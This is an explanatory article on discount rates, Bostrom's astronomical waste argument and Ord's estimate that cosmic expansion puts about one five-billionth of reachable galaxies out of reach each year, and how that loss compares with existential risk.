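# Cosmic Expansion Loss as a Discount Rate

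## Discount rates and the shrinking reachable universe

Each year the expansion of space carries a few more galaxies so far away that nothing leaving Earth afterwards, even at the speed of light, could ever reach them. Several writers have proposed treating this as the loss from delay, since a civilisation that will eventually settle space forgoes the resources that move out of reach during each year it waits. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the standard model of cosmology to estimate the loss at about one part in five billion a year.

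The cosmic loss rate, λ, is the fraction of attainable resources lost for each year of delay. In the proposal, it replaces the rate of time preference that economists usually use, so that rate needs explaining first.

### Discount factors and half-lives

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future cost or benefit loses weight in a decision made today. Suppose a project will yield 100 units of benefit in 50 years, and the rate is 3 per cent. The discount factor, meaning the present worth of one unit that arrives after t years, is e^(−rt). Here that is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, so the 100 units are worth about 22 now. A project that secured them for 20 would be worth doing, and one that cost 25 would not. (Compounding once a year instead of continuously gives 23.)

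This kind of decay is exponential, meaning that the same fraction of what remains disappears every year. Any benefit therefore loses half its weight over a fixed period, the half-life, which equals 0.693 divided by the rate. The half-life is 23 years at 3 per cent and 69 years at 1 per cent. Over long periods, small differences in the rate produce enormous differences in weight, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves stresses in her survey of the field, *Discounting for climate change*. After 200 years, a benefit keeps about 13.5 per cent of its weight at the lower rate and 0.25 per cent at the higher.

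Over longer periods, even the lower rate gives future welfare almost no weight. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a million people alive 1,500 years from now, whose combined welfare, at 1 per cent, counts for less than a third of one living person's. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord notes that at the same rate, damage that begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years is less bad than a single year of the same damage today. This is because, at 1 per cent, even endless damage at a constant level counts only as much as 100 years of it undiscounted, and a 500-year delay multiplies that by e^(−5), or 0.0067, which leaves about two thirds of a year.

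### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually assemble the rate from parts, with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit counts for less merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

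Greaves derives the formula from the problem of a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing at every date, with a weight on each date that may fall over time. The planner considers giving up a little consumption now for one more unit in year t. That unit can be worth less than a unit today because the weight falls, at rate ρ, or because people in year t are richer and benefit less from it. If consumption grows by g per cent a year, and each 1 per cent of extra consumption cuts the value of a further unit by η per cent, that value falls by ηg per cent a year. Adding the two rates of decline gives a discount rate of ρ + ηg.

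η is the hardest of the three quantities to picture. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a thought experiment in which money is moved in a leaky bucket from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000. The question is how much can leak before the transfer stops being an improvement. Someone who answers 60 per cent has an η of 1, meaning they think an extra pound does half as much good to someone twice as rich. At an η of 2, it does a quarter as much.

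With ρ at 1 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and η at 1, the formula gives 3 per cent, the rate used in the opening calculation. Discounting only for the recipients' greater wealth would reduce the 100 units to 37, and discounting only for lateness would reduce them to 61. Discounting for both reduces them to 22.

These reductions have different kinds of justification. The growth term depends on a forecast. If later generations are poorer, g is negative and the formula gives their gains more weight than gains today. The term also has little to do with whether later generations exist, since it measures only what a little more consumption is worth to people who exist at that time.

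Ord defines pure time preference as the discount that remains after allowing for greater wealth, the lower probability that distant benefits will arrive, and the chance that society has ceased to exist. That last chance depends on the hazard rate h, the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would end the stream of future value. If h is constant, the chance that anyone is still there after t years is e^(−ht), which has the same form as a discount factor. Some economists set ρ, the rate of pure time preference, equal to h, which makes the two easy to confuse. But a person who cares equally about every generation, and so has no pure time preference, still has good reason to discount at h. *The discount rate is not zero* reports that Ord would discount the far future only for the rate of catastrophe.

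### Should lateness count at all?

Most philosophers set ρ to zero, while economists are divided. The basic argument for zero is impartiality, since the value of curing a headache does not seem to depend on when someone has it. Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which a woman named Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next century, and everyone else's wellbeing would be the same either way. The later life is better for her and worse for nobody, yet a planner with a positive ρ may rank it lower.

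An argument against a zero rate is Kenneth Arrow's calculation that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, it would oblige the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway. That does seem too much, but it is less clear that ρ should change, since raising η also reduces the required saving, and does so because the beneficiaries are richer, not because they live later. A more technical worry is that an endless undiscounted stream of value can add up to infinity, so that no plan comes out best. Partha Dasgupta replies that any positive rate, however small, would solve this problem.

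The disagreement over discount rates doesn't affect some questions about the far future. Ord considers a technology that humanity has probability s of surviving and that, if humanity survives, multiplies the quality of all later life by k. If V is the value of the future without the technology, the gamble has an expected value of skV. It breaks even when skV = V. V cancels, leaving s = 1/k, so the break-even probability doesn't depend on the discount rate.

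Delay is different, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose the whole stream of future value begins a year late but is otherwise unchanged. Its value today falls by about 1 per cent if ρ is 1 per cent, but if ρ is zero it falls only if something is used up or lost during the wait. Anyone who rejects pure time preference but still wants to count delay as a loss of value therefore has to find a physical loss, and the expansion of the universe causes one.

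### How galaxies go out of reach

Cosmologists measure the distance to a galaxy in two ways. Proper distance is the ordinary kind, and it grows as space expands. The astrophysicist Tamara Davis describes it as the distance a chain of observers would measure if they all laid their rulers end to end at the same cosmic instant (*Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*, 2003). Comoving distance is proper distance divided by the scale factor, which is 1 today and will be 2 when the gaps between distant galaxies have doubled. Dividing by the scale factor removes the effect of expansion, so a galaxy's comoving distance from Earth hardly changes, and galaxies can serve as a fixed grid for measuring a journey.

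Light slows down on that grid as the universe expands. It always passes local observers at the same speed, but when the scale factor is 2, it covers only half a comoving light year in a year. Whether it can reach a given galaxy depends on the total of these shrinking distances over unlimited time.

Light leaving now can reach only a limited distance because the expansion of space is speeding up, as observations since the late 1990s indicate. In a universe that contained only matter, gravity would keep slowing the expansion, and light would eventually reach any galaxy. In the standard model, ΛCDM, a "cosmological constant", a form of dark energy whose density stays the same as space grows, causes the acceleration. Ord writes that lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. If space were already growing at that pace, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light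 years in the first 12 billion years and 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion. The distance covered in each 12-billion-year period would keep halving, so the total would never pass 17.3 billion. The expansion has not quite settled into that pattern, and the actual limit is about 16.5 billion light years.

That limit is the event horizon. Astronomers such as Davis define it as the boundary between events that observers here will be able to see at some time and those they never will. Ord defines it by the signals we send instead, since a signal sent from here today has the same maximum range as one sent towards us. He calls the region inside the horizon the affectable universe, because it holds everything an action on Earth today could still influence.

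The event horizon is easy to confuse with two other boundaries. One is the edge of the observable universe, 46.4 billion light years away, which marks how far light has been able to come since the Big Bang. Its radius and that of the event horizon sum to 62.9 billion light years, the furthest that light can travel in the entire history of the universe, and light has already covered about three quarters of that distance. Because volume goes with the cube of the radius, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can observe are still within reach. The other boundary is the Hubble sphere, at about 14.4 billion light years, beyond which galaxies recede faster than light. Davis found that even specialists mistook it for a horizon. Light from a galaxy somewhat beyond it can still reach us. The expansion at first carries the light away, but the sphere itself grows, and once it has overtaken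 the light, the light begins to approach us. Signals sent outward can likewise reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light today.

After a galaxy crosses the event horizon, its old light keeps arriving, gradually growing fainter and redder. The astrophysicist Abraham Loeb calculated that the galaxy's image slows and freezes (Loeb (2002), in *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*). For example, a source whose light now reaches Earth stretched to six times its original wavelength will never appear older than about 6.4 billion years.

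### What remains, and how much there is

Some galaxies will always stay within reach, because expansion separates only things that no force holds together. The forces that bind an atom, a planet or a galaxy are easily strong enough to resist it. Ord compares a bound system to two weights on a stretching rubber sheet, which stay together if the spring joining them is strong enough. Gravity binds the Milky Way in this way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years these will be all that anyone starting from here can reach. Loeb also counts the Virgo cluster, with its thousand or so galaxies, among those that will stay nearby. On either view, what remains is a minute part of what is reachable now.

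Ord estimates the current number of galaxies in the affectable universe by multiplying its volume by the estimated density of galaxies. The result is about 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain; faint small galaxies could raise it considerably. Together, these galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Only light could reach them all. Spacecraft averaging a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the galaxies.

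All of this assumes that dark energy is constant, or nearly so. Ord reports that measurements put the ratio of its pressure to its energy density within about 10 per cent of the value for a constant. A moderate departure in one direction would still leave a finite reachable region, while a large enough one would remove the limit. A departure in the other direction would end with expansion tearing apart galaxies and even atoms. Cosmologists have not ruled out these alternatives, so the yearly loss is a prediction of the best current model rather than an observation.

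### Existential risk and whose loss it is

Writers who estimate the loss from delay mostly want to compare it with the existential risk that haste brings. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an example of the second kind, and lists asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change among the possible causes. A year's delay removes a small fraction of what humanity could achieve, whereas an existential catastrophe removes all or nearly all of it. If the total is the same in both cases, a writer can express the loss from delay and the loss from existential risk as fractions of it, and compare them without knowing how large it is.

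That comparison depends on whose lives count towards the total. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count just as existing ones do, so when a galaxy becomes unreachable, the value of all the good lives people could have lived there is lost, even though nobody will ever suffer the loss. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create a happy person wrongs or harms nobody. Ord (2020), in *Population ethics and existential risk*, an appendix to his book *The Precipice*, objects that if creating a happy person makes nothing better, as such views imply, it is hard to explain why creating someone whose life is not worth living makes things worse.

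On the person-affecting view, the loss of reachable galaxies is nearly irrelevant, because hardly anyone now alive could expect to use them. Delay still harms people who grow old or die before the benefits arrive, but the expansion of the universe doesn't affect how fast that happens.

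## Bostrom's exchange of ten million years for one percentage point of risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, published eighteen years before Ord's estimate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated how much value is lost through delay on the impersonal view and compared that loss with existential risk. He concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He counted as waste unused starlight and energy that disappears into black holes, both of which an advanced civilisation could have used to support lives worth living. His calculation did not include losses from cosmic expansion.

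In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the loss from delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, and suggests "astronomical stakes" for that larger loss.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom counts only the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. A civilisation could settle far more than that, but he notes that the larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that some other civilisation won't get to parts of it first. He puts the number of stars at 10¹³ and the computing power that a civilisation could draw from each at 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is therefore

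10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

It is easy to confuse the number of people alive at once with the number of lives lost each second. An earlier version of the EA Forum entry gives 10²⁸ as the result of the same multiplication, but that is about the number of lives lost per second, which requires also dividing by the number of seconds in a lifetime.

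The figure of 10⁴² is probably the least secure. Bostrom takes it from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about planet-sized computers powered by stars, and the figure depends on a molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. The calculation also assumes that simulated people would have experiences that matter morally, so Bostrom repeats it with ten billion biological humans around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

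He also mentions a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, based on the rate at which entropy increases, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives lost for each century of delay. Bostrom sets this estimate aside because he wants a lower bound, and Cirkovic's figure assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of 10²³. Bostrom thinks the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. The choice between speed and safety doesn't depend on their being huge.

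### From lives to years

Bostrom argues that the chance of ever settling space matters much more than the date. An existential catastrophe could prevent settlement permanently, whereas people today could realistically change its date by only years or decades, and galaxies last for billions of years. Considered alone, the loss of lives from delay would seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. On a utilitarian count, a person who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than nearly any other philanthropist.

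Bostrom doesn't show how he arrived at ten million years, but the working is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the stars could support a constant population for L years, and burn at the same pace whether or not anyone uses them. A delay of d years then wastes a fraction d/L of the total value. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves one hundredth of the total, in expectation. The two are equal when

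d = 0.01 × L

If L is one billion years, d is ten million years. Galaxies last several billion years, which would explain why Bostrom writes "over 10 million". The number of lives cancels because it multiplies both sides. Travel time hardly matters either, since a late start delays every arrival by the same amount.

The formula is exact only if the safer course makes survival certain. If humanity would otherwise have an even chance of surviving, the expected loss from delay is smaller, because half the time there would be no expansion to delay. The break-even delay then rises to nearly 20 million years.

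Bostrom never states a yearly rate of loss, but his exchange implies an upper limit. If a delay of ten million years wastes at most 1% of the total, the average yearly loss is at most one part in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. At Ord's rate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which measures a different loss, a delay would have to last about 56 million years to equal one percentage point of risk.

Bostrom goes further than this arithmetic allows when he claims that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. At 10⁻⁹ a year, a decade of delay loses one part in 100 million. A precaution that took a decade and lowered existential risk by only one part in a billion would therefore do more harm than good. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, so the exception matters little in practice for delays of years or decades, but it makes his maxim, "Minimize existential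 risk!", an approximation. At either 10⁻⁹ or Ord's rate, 100 million years would be too long a delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements unrelated to catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objects that many kinds of action might affect humanity's long-term potential, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't favour existential risk reduction over the rest. For example, if better institutions at the time of settlement would make the whole future 1 per cent better, they would also be worth ten million years of delay by Bostrom's formula. His exchange favours improving the long-term future over hastening it, but doesn't settle which improvement to work on.

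The exchange also depends on the impersonal view, as Bostrom acknowledges. On the person-affecting view, if nobody now alive will survive to benefit from settlement, extinction would take some 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but no longer overriding.

He then argues that everyone should put the chance that some present people will live long enough to benefit at about 1 per cent or more, because technological forecasting has a poor record. Those people might gain enormously, but only if advanced technology arrives in time to keep them alive. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the danger that present people die of old age against the danger that a catastrophe kills everyone. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

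### How much time discounting Bostrom allows

Bostrom first assumes that a person's welfare counts just as much however many other happy people exist and whenever it occurs. He then relaxes both assumptions and allows that "some degree" of time discounting would leave his conclusion unchanged, but he doesn't say how much. In a note, he adds that utilitarians commonly reject time discounting for moral goods but may have to compromise because an action could conceivably affect an infinite number of people, a possibility he leaves aside.

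He makes the concession before he brings in existential risk, so it defends the conclusion that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. That conclusion can still hold, though only just, under a fairly ordinary rate of pure time preference. Most of the supercluster's stars are millions of light years away, and at 1 per cent a year, a life a million years from now has a weight of e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. Stars that settlers could reach within a thousand years would keep about one part in 22,000 of their value. Bostrom's figures allow 10²⁵ simulated people for each star, so leaving even one of these stars unused would still be an immense loss.

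Bostrom's ten-million-year exchange is far more sensitive to the discount rate, ρ. If ρ is 1 per cent a year, postponing the whole future by a year reduces its present value by about 1 per cent, so one percentage point of risk is worth one year of delay. If ρ is 0.1 per cent, it is worth ten years. It is worth ten million years only if ρ is below 10⁻⁹ a year. Justifying a 50-year delay for one percentage point allows a higher rate, up to about 0.02 per cent, which is still well below the rates in the earlier examples.

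Someone who discounts only to keep an endless stream of value finite can still accept Bostrom's exchange, because a rate far below 10⁻⁹ would be enough. A moral argument for caring less about later people would do more to undermine the exchange. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that moral concern for future wellbeing should decline over time, for reasons that include equality and special duties (obligations to particular people). If that concern halved every 70 years, the discount rate would be about 1 per cent, which would reduce Bostrom's ten million years to about one year.

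### The age of the universe as evidence

Bostrom's limit depends on how long galaxies will last. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, a post on the blog Rational Altruist, starts from how long the universe has already lasted. The EA Forum entry, which credits the argument to him, puts that age at about ten billion years. On this view, before looking at evidence about particular processes, nobody should expect them to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of the universe's value a year. That is a tenth of the limit implied by Bostrom's exchange, and it would make one percentage point of risk worth 100 million years of delay.

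The inference is strongest for a loss whose rate has been constant since the beginning. At one part in ten billion a year, 37 per cent of the original resources would remain after ten billion years. At one part in a billion, only 0.005 per cent would remain, and at one part in 100 million, effectively nothing would. Astronomers see galaxies full of stars that still have fuel, so a constant loss can't have been much faster than Christiano's figure. The inference also covers processes nobody has thought of, which is its main advantage over a direct estimate such as Ord's.

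The argument does not apply to a loss that began recently or is speeding up. Because the risk of death rises with age, an 80-year-old has roughly nine years left and uses up about a ninth of their remaining life in a year, whereas the argument would predict about an eightieth. The expansion of space has sped up only in the last several billion years, so its long history alone is a poor guide to what it will do next. Similarly, if one of the rival civilisations in Bostrom's note began to spread recently, it could take resources much faster than the universe's past would suggest.

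Even for a process with no trend, age can make a fast loss improbable but cannot rule it out. Suppose a process will last for some unknown total time, and people are equally likely to find themselves at any point in it. There is then a 1 in 11 chance that they are in its last eleventh, with at most a tenth as much time left as has already passed. For a universe ten billion years old, this reasoning gives a 9 per cent chance that everything runs out within a billion years, and a 1 per cent chance that it runs out within 100 million.

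These unlikely cases have a large effect on the average. If whatever remains disappears evenly over the time left, the expected loss next year is about two parts in a billion, roughly twenty times Christiano's figure. Much of that comes from the small chance that everything is about to run out, so the average yearly loss is lower over a long delay. One percentage point of risk would still be worth a delay of around 15 million years.

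A selection effect weakens the argument further. Intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, so any who exist will look back on a long past, even if sudden destruction is likely in universes like theirs. This effect matters most for catastrophes that would leave no observers. For gradual losses, astronomers can check how much is left.

The age of the universe is therefore best used as a first guess, to be replaced by measurements where possible. The entry uses it in roughly this way and adds that the evidence so far seems consistent with it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic give one such measurement, a decline in star formation over one to ten billion years, which corresponds to a rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The faster end of that range is ten times Christiano's figure. Ord's rate is nearly twice Christiano's, which is close enough for a limit stated with "or so". But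 cosmologists infer the age of the universe largely from its expansion, so a match between its age and the loss from expansion is only partly independent confirmation.

### A billionth against a thousandth

At one part in ten billion a year, a decade of delay loses about a billionth of all attainable value. The EA Forum entry compares this with a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade, which gives an expected loss of a thousandth of that value, a million times as much. With Ord's rate, the ratio is about 560,000. The 0.1 per cent figure is illustrative and equivalent to a hazard rate of about one in 10,000 a year, but the true risk would have to be a million times lower for the two losses to be equal.

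This comparison sets the total loss from a decade's delay against the total loss from a decade's risk. Whether to wait depends on how much of the risk waiting would remove. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk by more than one part in a billion, a millionth of the 0.1 per cent. But if the yearly risk stays the same and people spend ten more years exposed to it, the delay adds another 0.1 per cent of risk and wastes the resources as well.

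The entry tries to close this gap with the empirical claim that most existential risk comes from new technologies, so a change in the pace of technology will alter the risk far more than the waste. If this is right, anyone choosing between speed and delay can almost ignore the waste and ask which course is safer. Speed could still be safer if faster progress would shorten a dangerous period without making it more dangerous.

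## Ord's estimate of one part in five billion a year

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects the argument that humanity should develop intergalactic travel as fast as it can because whole galaxies go out of reach every year. The yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach, and he thinks this fraction matters more than the number of galaxies. A year later, in *The Edges of Our Universe*, he set out the cosmology behind the figure. Ord calculates the loss from one known process, cosmic expansion, whereas Christiano inferred a limit from the age of the universe.

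Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, which amounts to thousands of stars every second. Three is an average, because gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, and all the members of a group become unreachable at about the same time. The rate for stars is much less certain. Ord's range for the total number of stars implies a loss of about 6,000 to 600,000 a second.

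As a fraction of the total, the loss adds up slowly. At one part in five billion a year, a million years of delay loses one part in 5,000, and losing 1 per cent takes 50 million years, more than 150 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Ord concludes that there is no real cause to rush, although a delay of a billion years would put about a fifth of the currently reachable galaxies out of reach.

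### Deriving the rate

The estimate needs only the radius of the affectable universe and basic geometry. If two flashes of light leave Earth in the same direction, one today and the other a year from now, the first will be one light year ahead when the second leaves. Expansion then slows both equally on the comoving grid, so the gap stays at one comoving light year forever. If the first can travel at most 16.5 billion light years, the second can travel at most one light year less.

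A year's delay therefore loses a shell one light year thick from the outside of a sphere of radius R. The shell has a volume of 4πR² × 1 and the whole sphere has a volume of (4/3)πR³, so the fraction lost is

λ = 3/R

with R in light years. If R is 16.5 billion, λ is 1.82 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 5.5 billion. Slightly different measurements of the expansion put R at about 16.7 billion, which gives 1.80 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord's round figure of one part in five billion overstates the loss by about a tenth.

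The same shell accounts for the loss of three galaxies a year. Its volume equals that of about 3,400 cubes, each a million light years on a side, and Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube. While the reachable universe shrinks in radius by one light year a year, the observable universe grows by the same amount. Because its surface is nearly eight times as large, the observable universe gains about 25 galaxies a year, or strictly the gas from which they will form.

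R can also be calculated from the speeds at which galaxies recede. These speeds are proportional to distance and reach the speed of light at the Hubble sphere. According to *Approximate LCDM Expansion in Simplified Math (Part 4)*, a tutorial on Physics Forums, a galaxy now receding at more than 1.144 times the speed of light is too far away for any signal sent today to ever reach it. Multiplying the sphere's radius of 14.4 billion light years by 1.144 gives an R of 16.5 billion light years. Both calculations rely on the standard model and similar measurements, so their agreement checks the mathematics but not the cosmology.

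### Why the rate hardly changes

For λ to work as a single yearly rate, it has to stay roughly the same over the delays in question. The formula 3/R gives the loss today, when the scale factor is 1. At a later date, when the scale factor is a, light covers only 1/a comoving light years in a year. The comoving radius of the affectable universe, r, will have shrunk too. The fraction lost per year is then

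λ = 3c/(a × r) = 3c/D

where c is the speed of light and D is the proper distance to the event horizon on that date. Ord doesn't give this formula, but it follows from his definitions, and his table of distances supplies the numbers to test it. When the universe is 150 billion years old, he puts the scale factor at 2,754 and the comoving radius at only 6.3 million light years. Multiplying them gives a D of about 17.3 billion light years, which is also the limit that he calculates for the very distant future.

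D can therefore grow only slightly, from between 16.5 and 16.7 billion light years now to 17.3 billion, and λ falls from 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the same period.

The event horizon is a sphere whose physical size hardly changes, while expansion keeps carrying galaxies out through its surface. Once the distances between galaxies double every 12 billion years, each doubling will leave an eighth as many galaxies inside a sphere of fixed size, because they will be twice as far apart in all three dimensions. An eighth is three halvings, so the number of reachable galaxies will halve every 4 billion years. At today's slightly higher rate, the half-life is about 3.9 billion years.

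The rate of loss was much less steady in the past. Ord's figures for a universe one billion years old give a D of 6.5 billion light years, so λ was then about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 100 million years, λ was about nine times its present value. The affectable universe now has about 2 per cent of the volume that light leaving at the Big Bang could have reached. Loss at today's rate throughout would have left about 8 per cent. The rate has since become steadier because matter, which once dominated the expansion, keeps thinning out, while dark energy in the standard model does not. Dark energy now makes up about 69 per cent of the total energy.

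If λ were exactly constant, the fraction still reachable after a delay of t years would be e^(−λt), the same form as a discount factor. The table compares Ord's results with that formula. The right-hand column is not from Ord.

| Delay | Galaxies lost, according to Ord | Loss at a constant 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% | 0.18% |
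| 100 million years | about 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 16.5% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | 83.5% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% | 99.9999999998% |

For delays of up to 10 billion years, the constant rate matches Ord's figures when its results are rounded as his are. Letting D grow as the standard model predicts changes the loss after 10 billion years only from 83.5 to 83.0 per cent. A constant rate is accurate enough for any delay that people might seriously consider.

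### Where the loss stops

Rounding can't explain the formula's error at 150 billion years. The formula leaves less than one of the present 20 billion galaxies, whereas Ord says the 55 in the Local Group will remain.

The formula assumes that galaxies fill space evenly, which is a good approximation across billions of light years but a poor one nearby. At the average density, a sphere with a radius of 6.3 million light years would contain about one galaxy. The Local Group has far more than that because gravity binds its members together. Eventually, no galaxies will remain to be lost between the Local Group and the event horizon, which will still be about 17.3 billion light years away.

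From then on, waiting causes no further loss from expansion. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation, when slower processes, such as the last stars burning out, set the limits. He puts the change about 150 billion years from now, between two earlier estimates he cites of roughly 100 billion and 175 billion years. The uncertainty hardly affects the total loss, because more than 99.9 per cent of the galaxies reachable today will already be out of reach after 40 billion years.

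### Slower spacecraft

It might seem that λ should be different for a civilisation whose spacecraft are slower than light. In fact, it is almost the same. A craft that averages a tenth of the speed of light always covers a tenth of the comoving distance that light would cover, which gives it a range of 1.65 billion light years. A year's delay shortens that range by a tenth of a light year. The fraction of the volume lost is

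3 × 0.1/(0.1 × R) = 3/R

and the speed cancels. With a thousandth as many galaxies in reach, this civilisation would lose about one every three centuries instead of three a year.

The same cancellation applies if the craft have to come back. At the speed of light, they could travel out at most half of R, about 8.2 billion light years, and a year's delay would shorten that distance by half a light year.

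As space expands, a coasting craft slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. To maintain its speed, it has to keep its engines running or break the journey into stages and accelerate again after each one. Ord expects a journey in many stages to average close to the craft's top speed. Coasting all the way could cut the craft's range by as much as half, but the fraction of reachable galaxies lost each year would be about the same once expansion has become exponential. Every launch would then take place under the same conditions, so a later craft could reach anything within the same proper distance at launch, but fewer galaxies would lie within that distance.

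Ord applies his percentages to speeds down to about 2 per cent of the speed of light. At that speed, a craft's range is about 330 million light years, barely enough for dense and empty regions to average out. With a shorter range, the loss would depend on which clusters were nearby. Slower craft also lose access to other groups of galaxies sooner, after about 80 billion years at 2 per cent of the speed of light. Below about 0.2 per cent, a craft launched from Earth couldn't escape the Milky Way, so the loss of distant galaxies wouldn't affect where it could go.

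### If dark energy is weakening

All these figures assume that dark energy keeps a constant density, which is less certain now than when Ord wrote. In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps tens of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) puts DESI's evidence at 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on which set of exploding stars is included, but finds only about 3σ in its own analysis. (At 3σ, chance alone would produce so large a discrepancy about once in 370 times, and physicists usually want 5σ before claiming a discovery.) In July 2026, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reported 2.7σ when combining DESI's data with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and 3.2σ with exploding stars added. According to Live Science's *'The dream has come true'*,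 six years of data from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, fit the standard model and a leading rival equally well. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes specialists who disagree about DESI's result. Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by it, while George Efstathiou is more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong than the team is that the result isn't a fluke. The first papers using DESI's full five-year map should appear by 2027, according to *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

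Weakening dark energy would normally lower λ. In the distant future, the expansion rate depends on the square root of dark energy's density. If that density halved and then stayed constant, D would eventually reach about 24.5 billion light years, and λ would fall to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If dark energy kept fading, λ could keep falling. Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, dispute DESI's claim but think the data point to a future dominated by matter. Gravity would then slow the expansion, no galaxy would go permanently out of reach, and λ would be zero.

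A collapsing universe would be an exception. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model of decaying dark energy to the data. They found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future in which dark energy's density becomes negative, which could make the universe collapse. That percentage depends on the model, so it isn't the probability of a collapse. But if the universe were going to collapse, each year of delay would use up part of its limited lifetime, a loss that 3c/D doesn't measure.

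### What a year of delay has to buy

Ord gives three improvements, any one of which would justify waiting a year. Spacecraft could become faster by one part in five billion, the chance of surviving until launch could rise by the same fraction, or civilisation could achieve that much more in each galaxy it reached.

The total value is the number of galaxies multiplied by what people achieve in each, so an equal proportional gain in achievement cancels the loss of one five-billionth of the galaxies. An increase in the chance of survival would also cancel the loss, provided it is the same proportion of the existing chance.

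Ord's required speed gain of one part in five billion exceeds what is needed to make up for a year's delay. Range is proportional to speed, and the number of galaxies within range grows with the cube of the range, so that gain would add about three parts in five billion to the galaxies within reach. The break-even gain is 1/R, or about one part in 16.5 billion. For a craft travelling at half the speed of light, this is 9 millimetres a second. A century's delay would break even if the craft became 0.9 metres a second faster, which is less than walking pace.

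The speed of light limits these gains, but even near that limit, a slightly faster craft could make up for a very long delay. Going from 99 per cent of the speed of light to almost 100 per cent would increase a craft's range by about 1 per cent, enough to offset a delay of some 165 million years.

Ord accepts delays of millions of years only if they bring some noticeable improvement. The reachable universe still shrinks by one part in five billion in a year when nobody improves the spacecraft, the chance of survival or the plans for settlement.

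Ord's figure also weights every galaxy equally, however late anyone arrives. The galaxies that a year's delay puts out of reach are at the edge of the affectable universe, and even light would take an almost unlimited time to get to them. Travellers at the speed of light could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. A civilisation that valued early arrival would therefore care less about losing the outermost galaxies, though it would also have to count the starlight that goes unused everywhere else while it waits.

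## Starlight and the burning out of stars

While a civilisation waits, stars in the galaxies it could still reach keep burning, and their light goes unused. Bostrom measured this waste in lost lives, but λ does not include it. How much it adds to the loss from delay depends on whether a civilisation could use only starlight or also get energy from the rest of the matter it reached.

### A year of unused light

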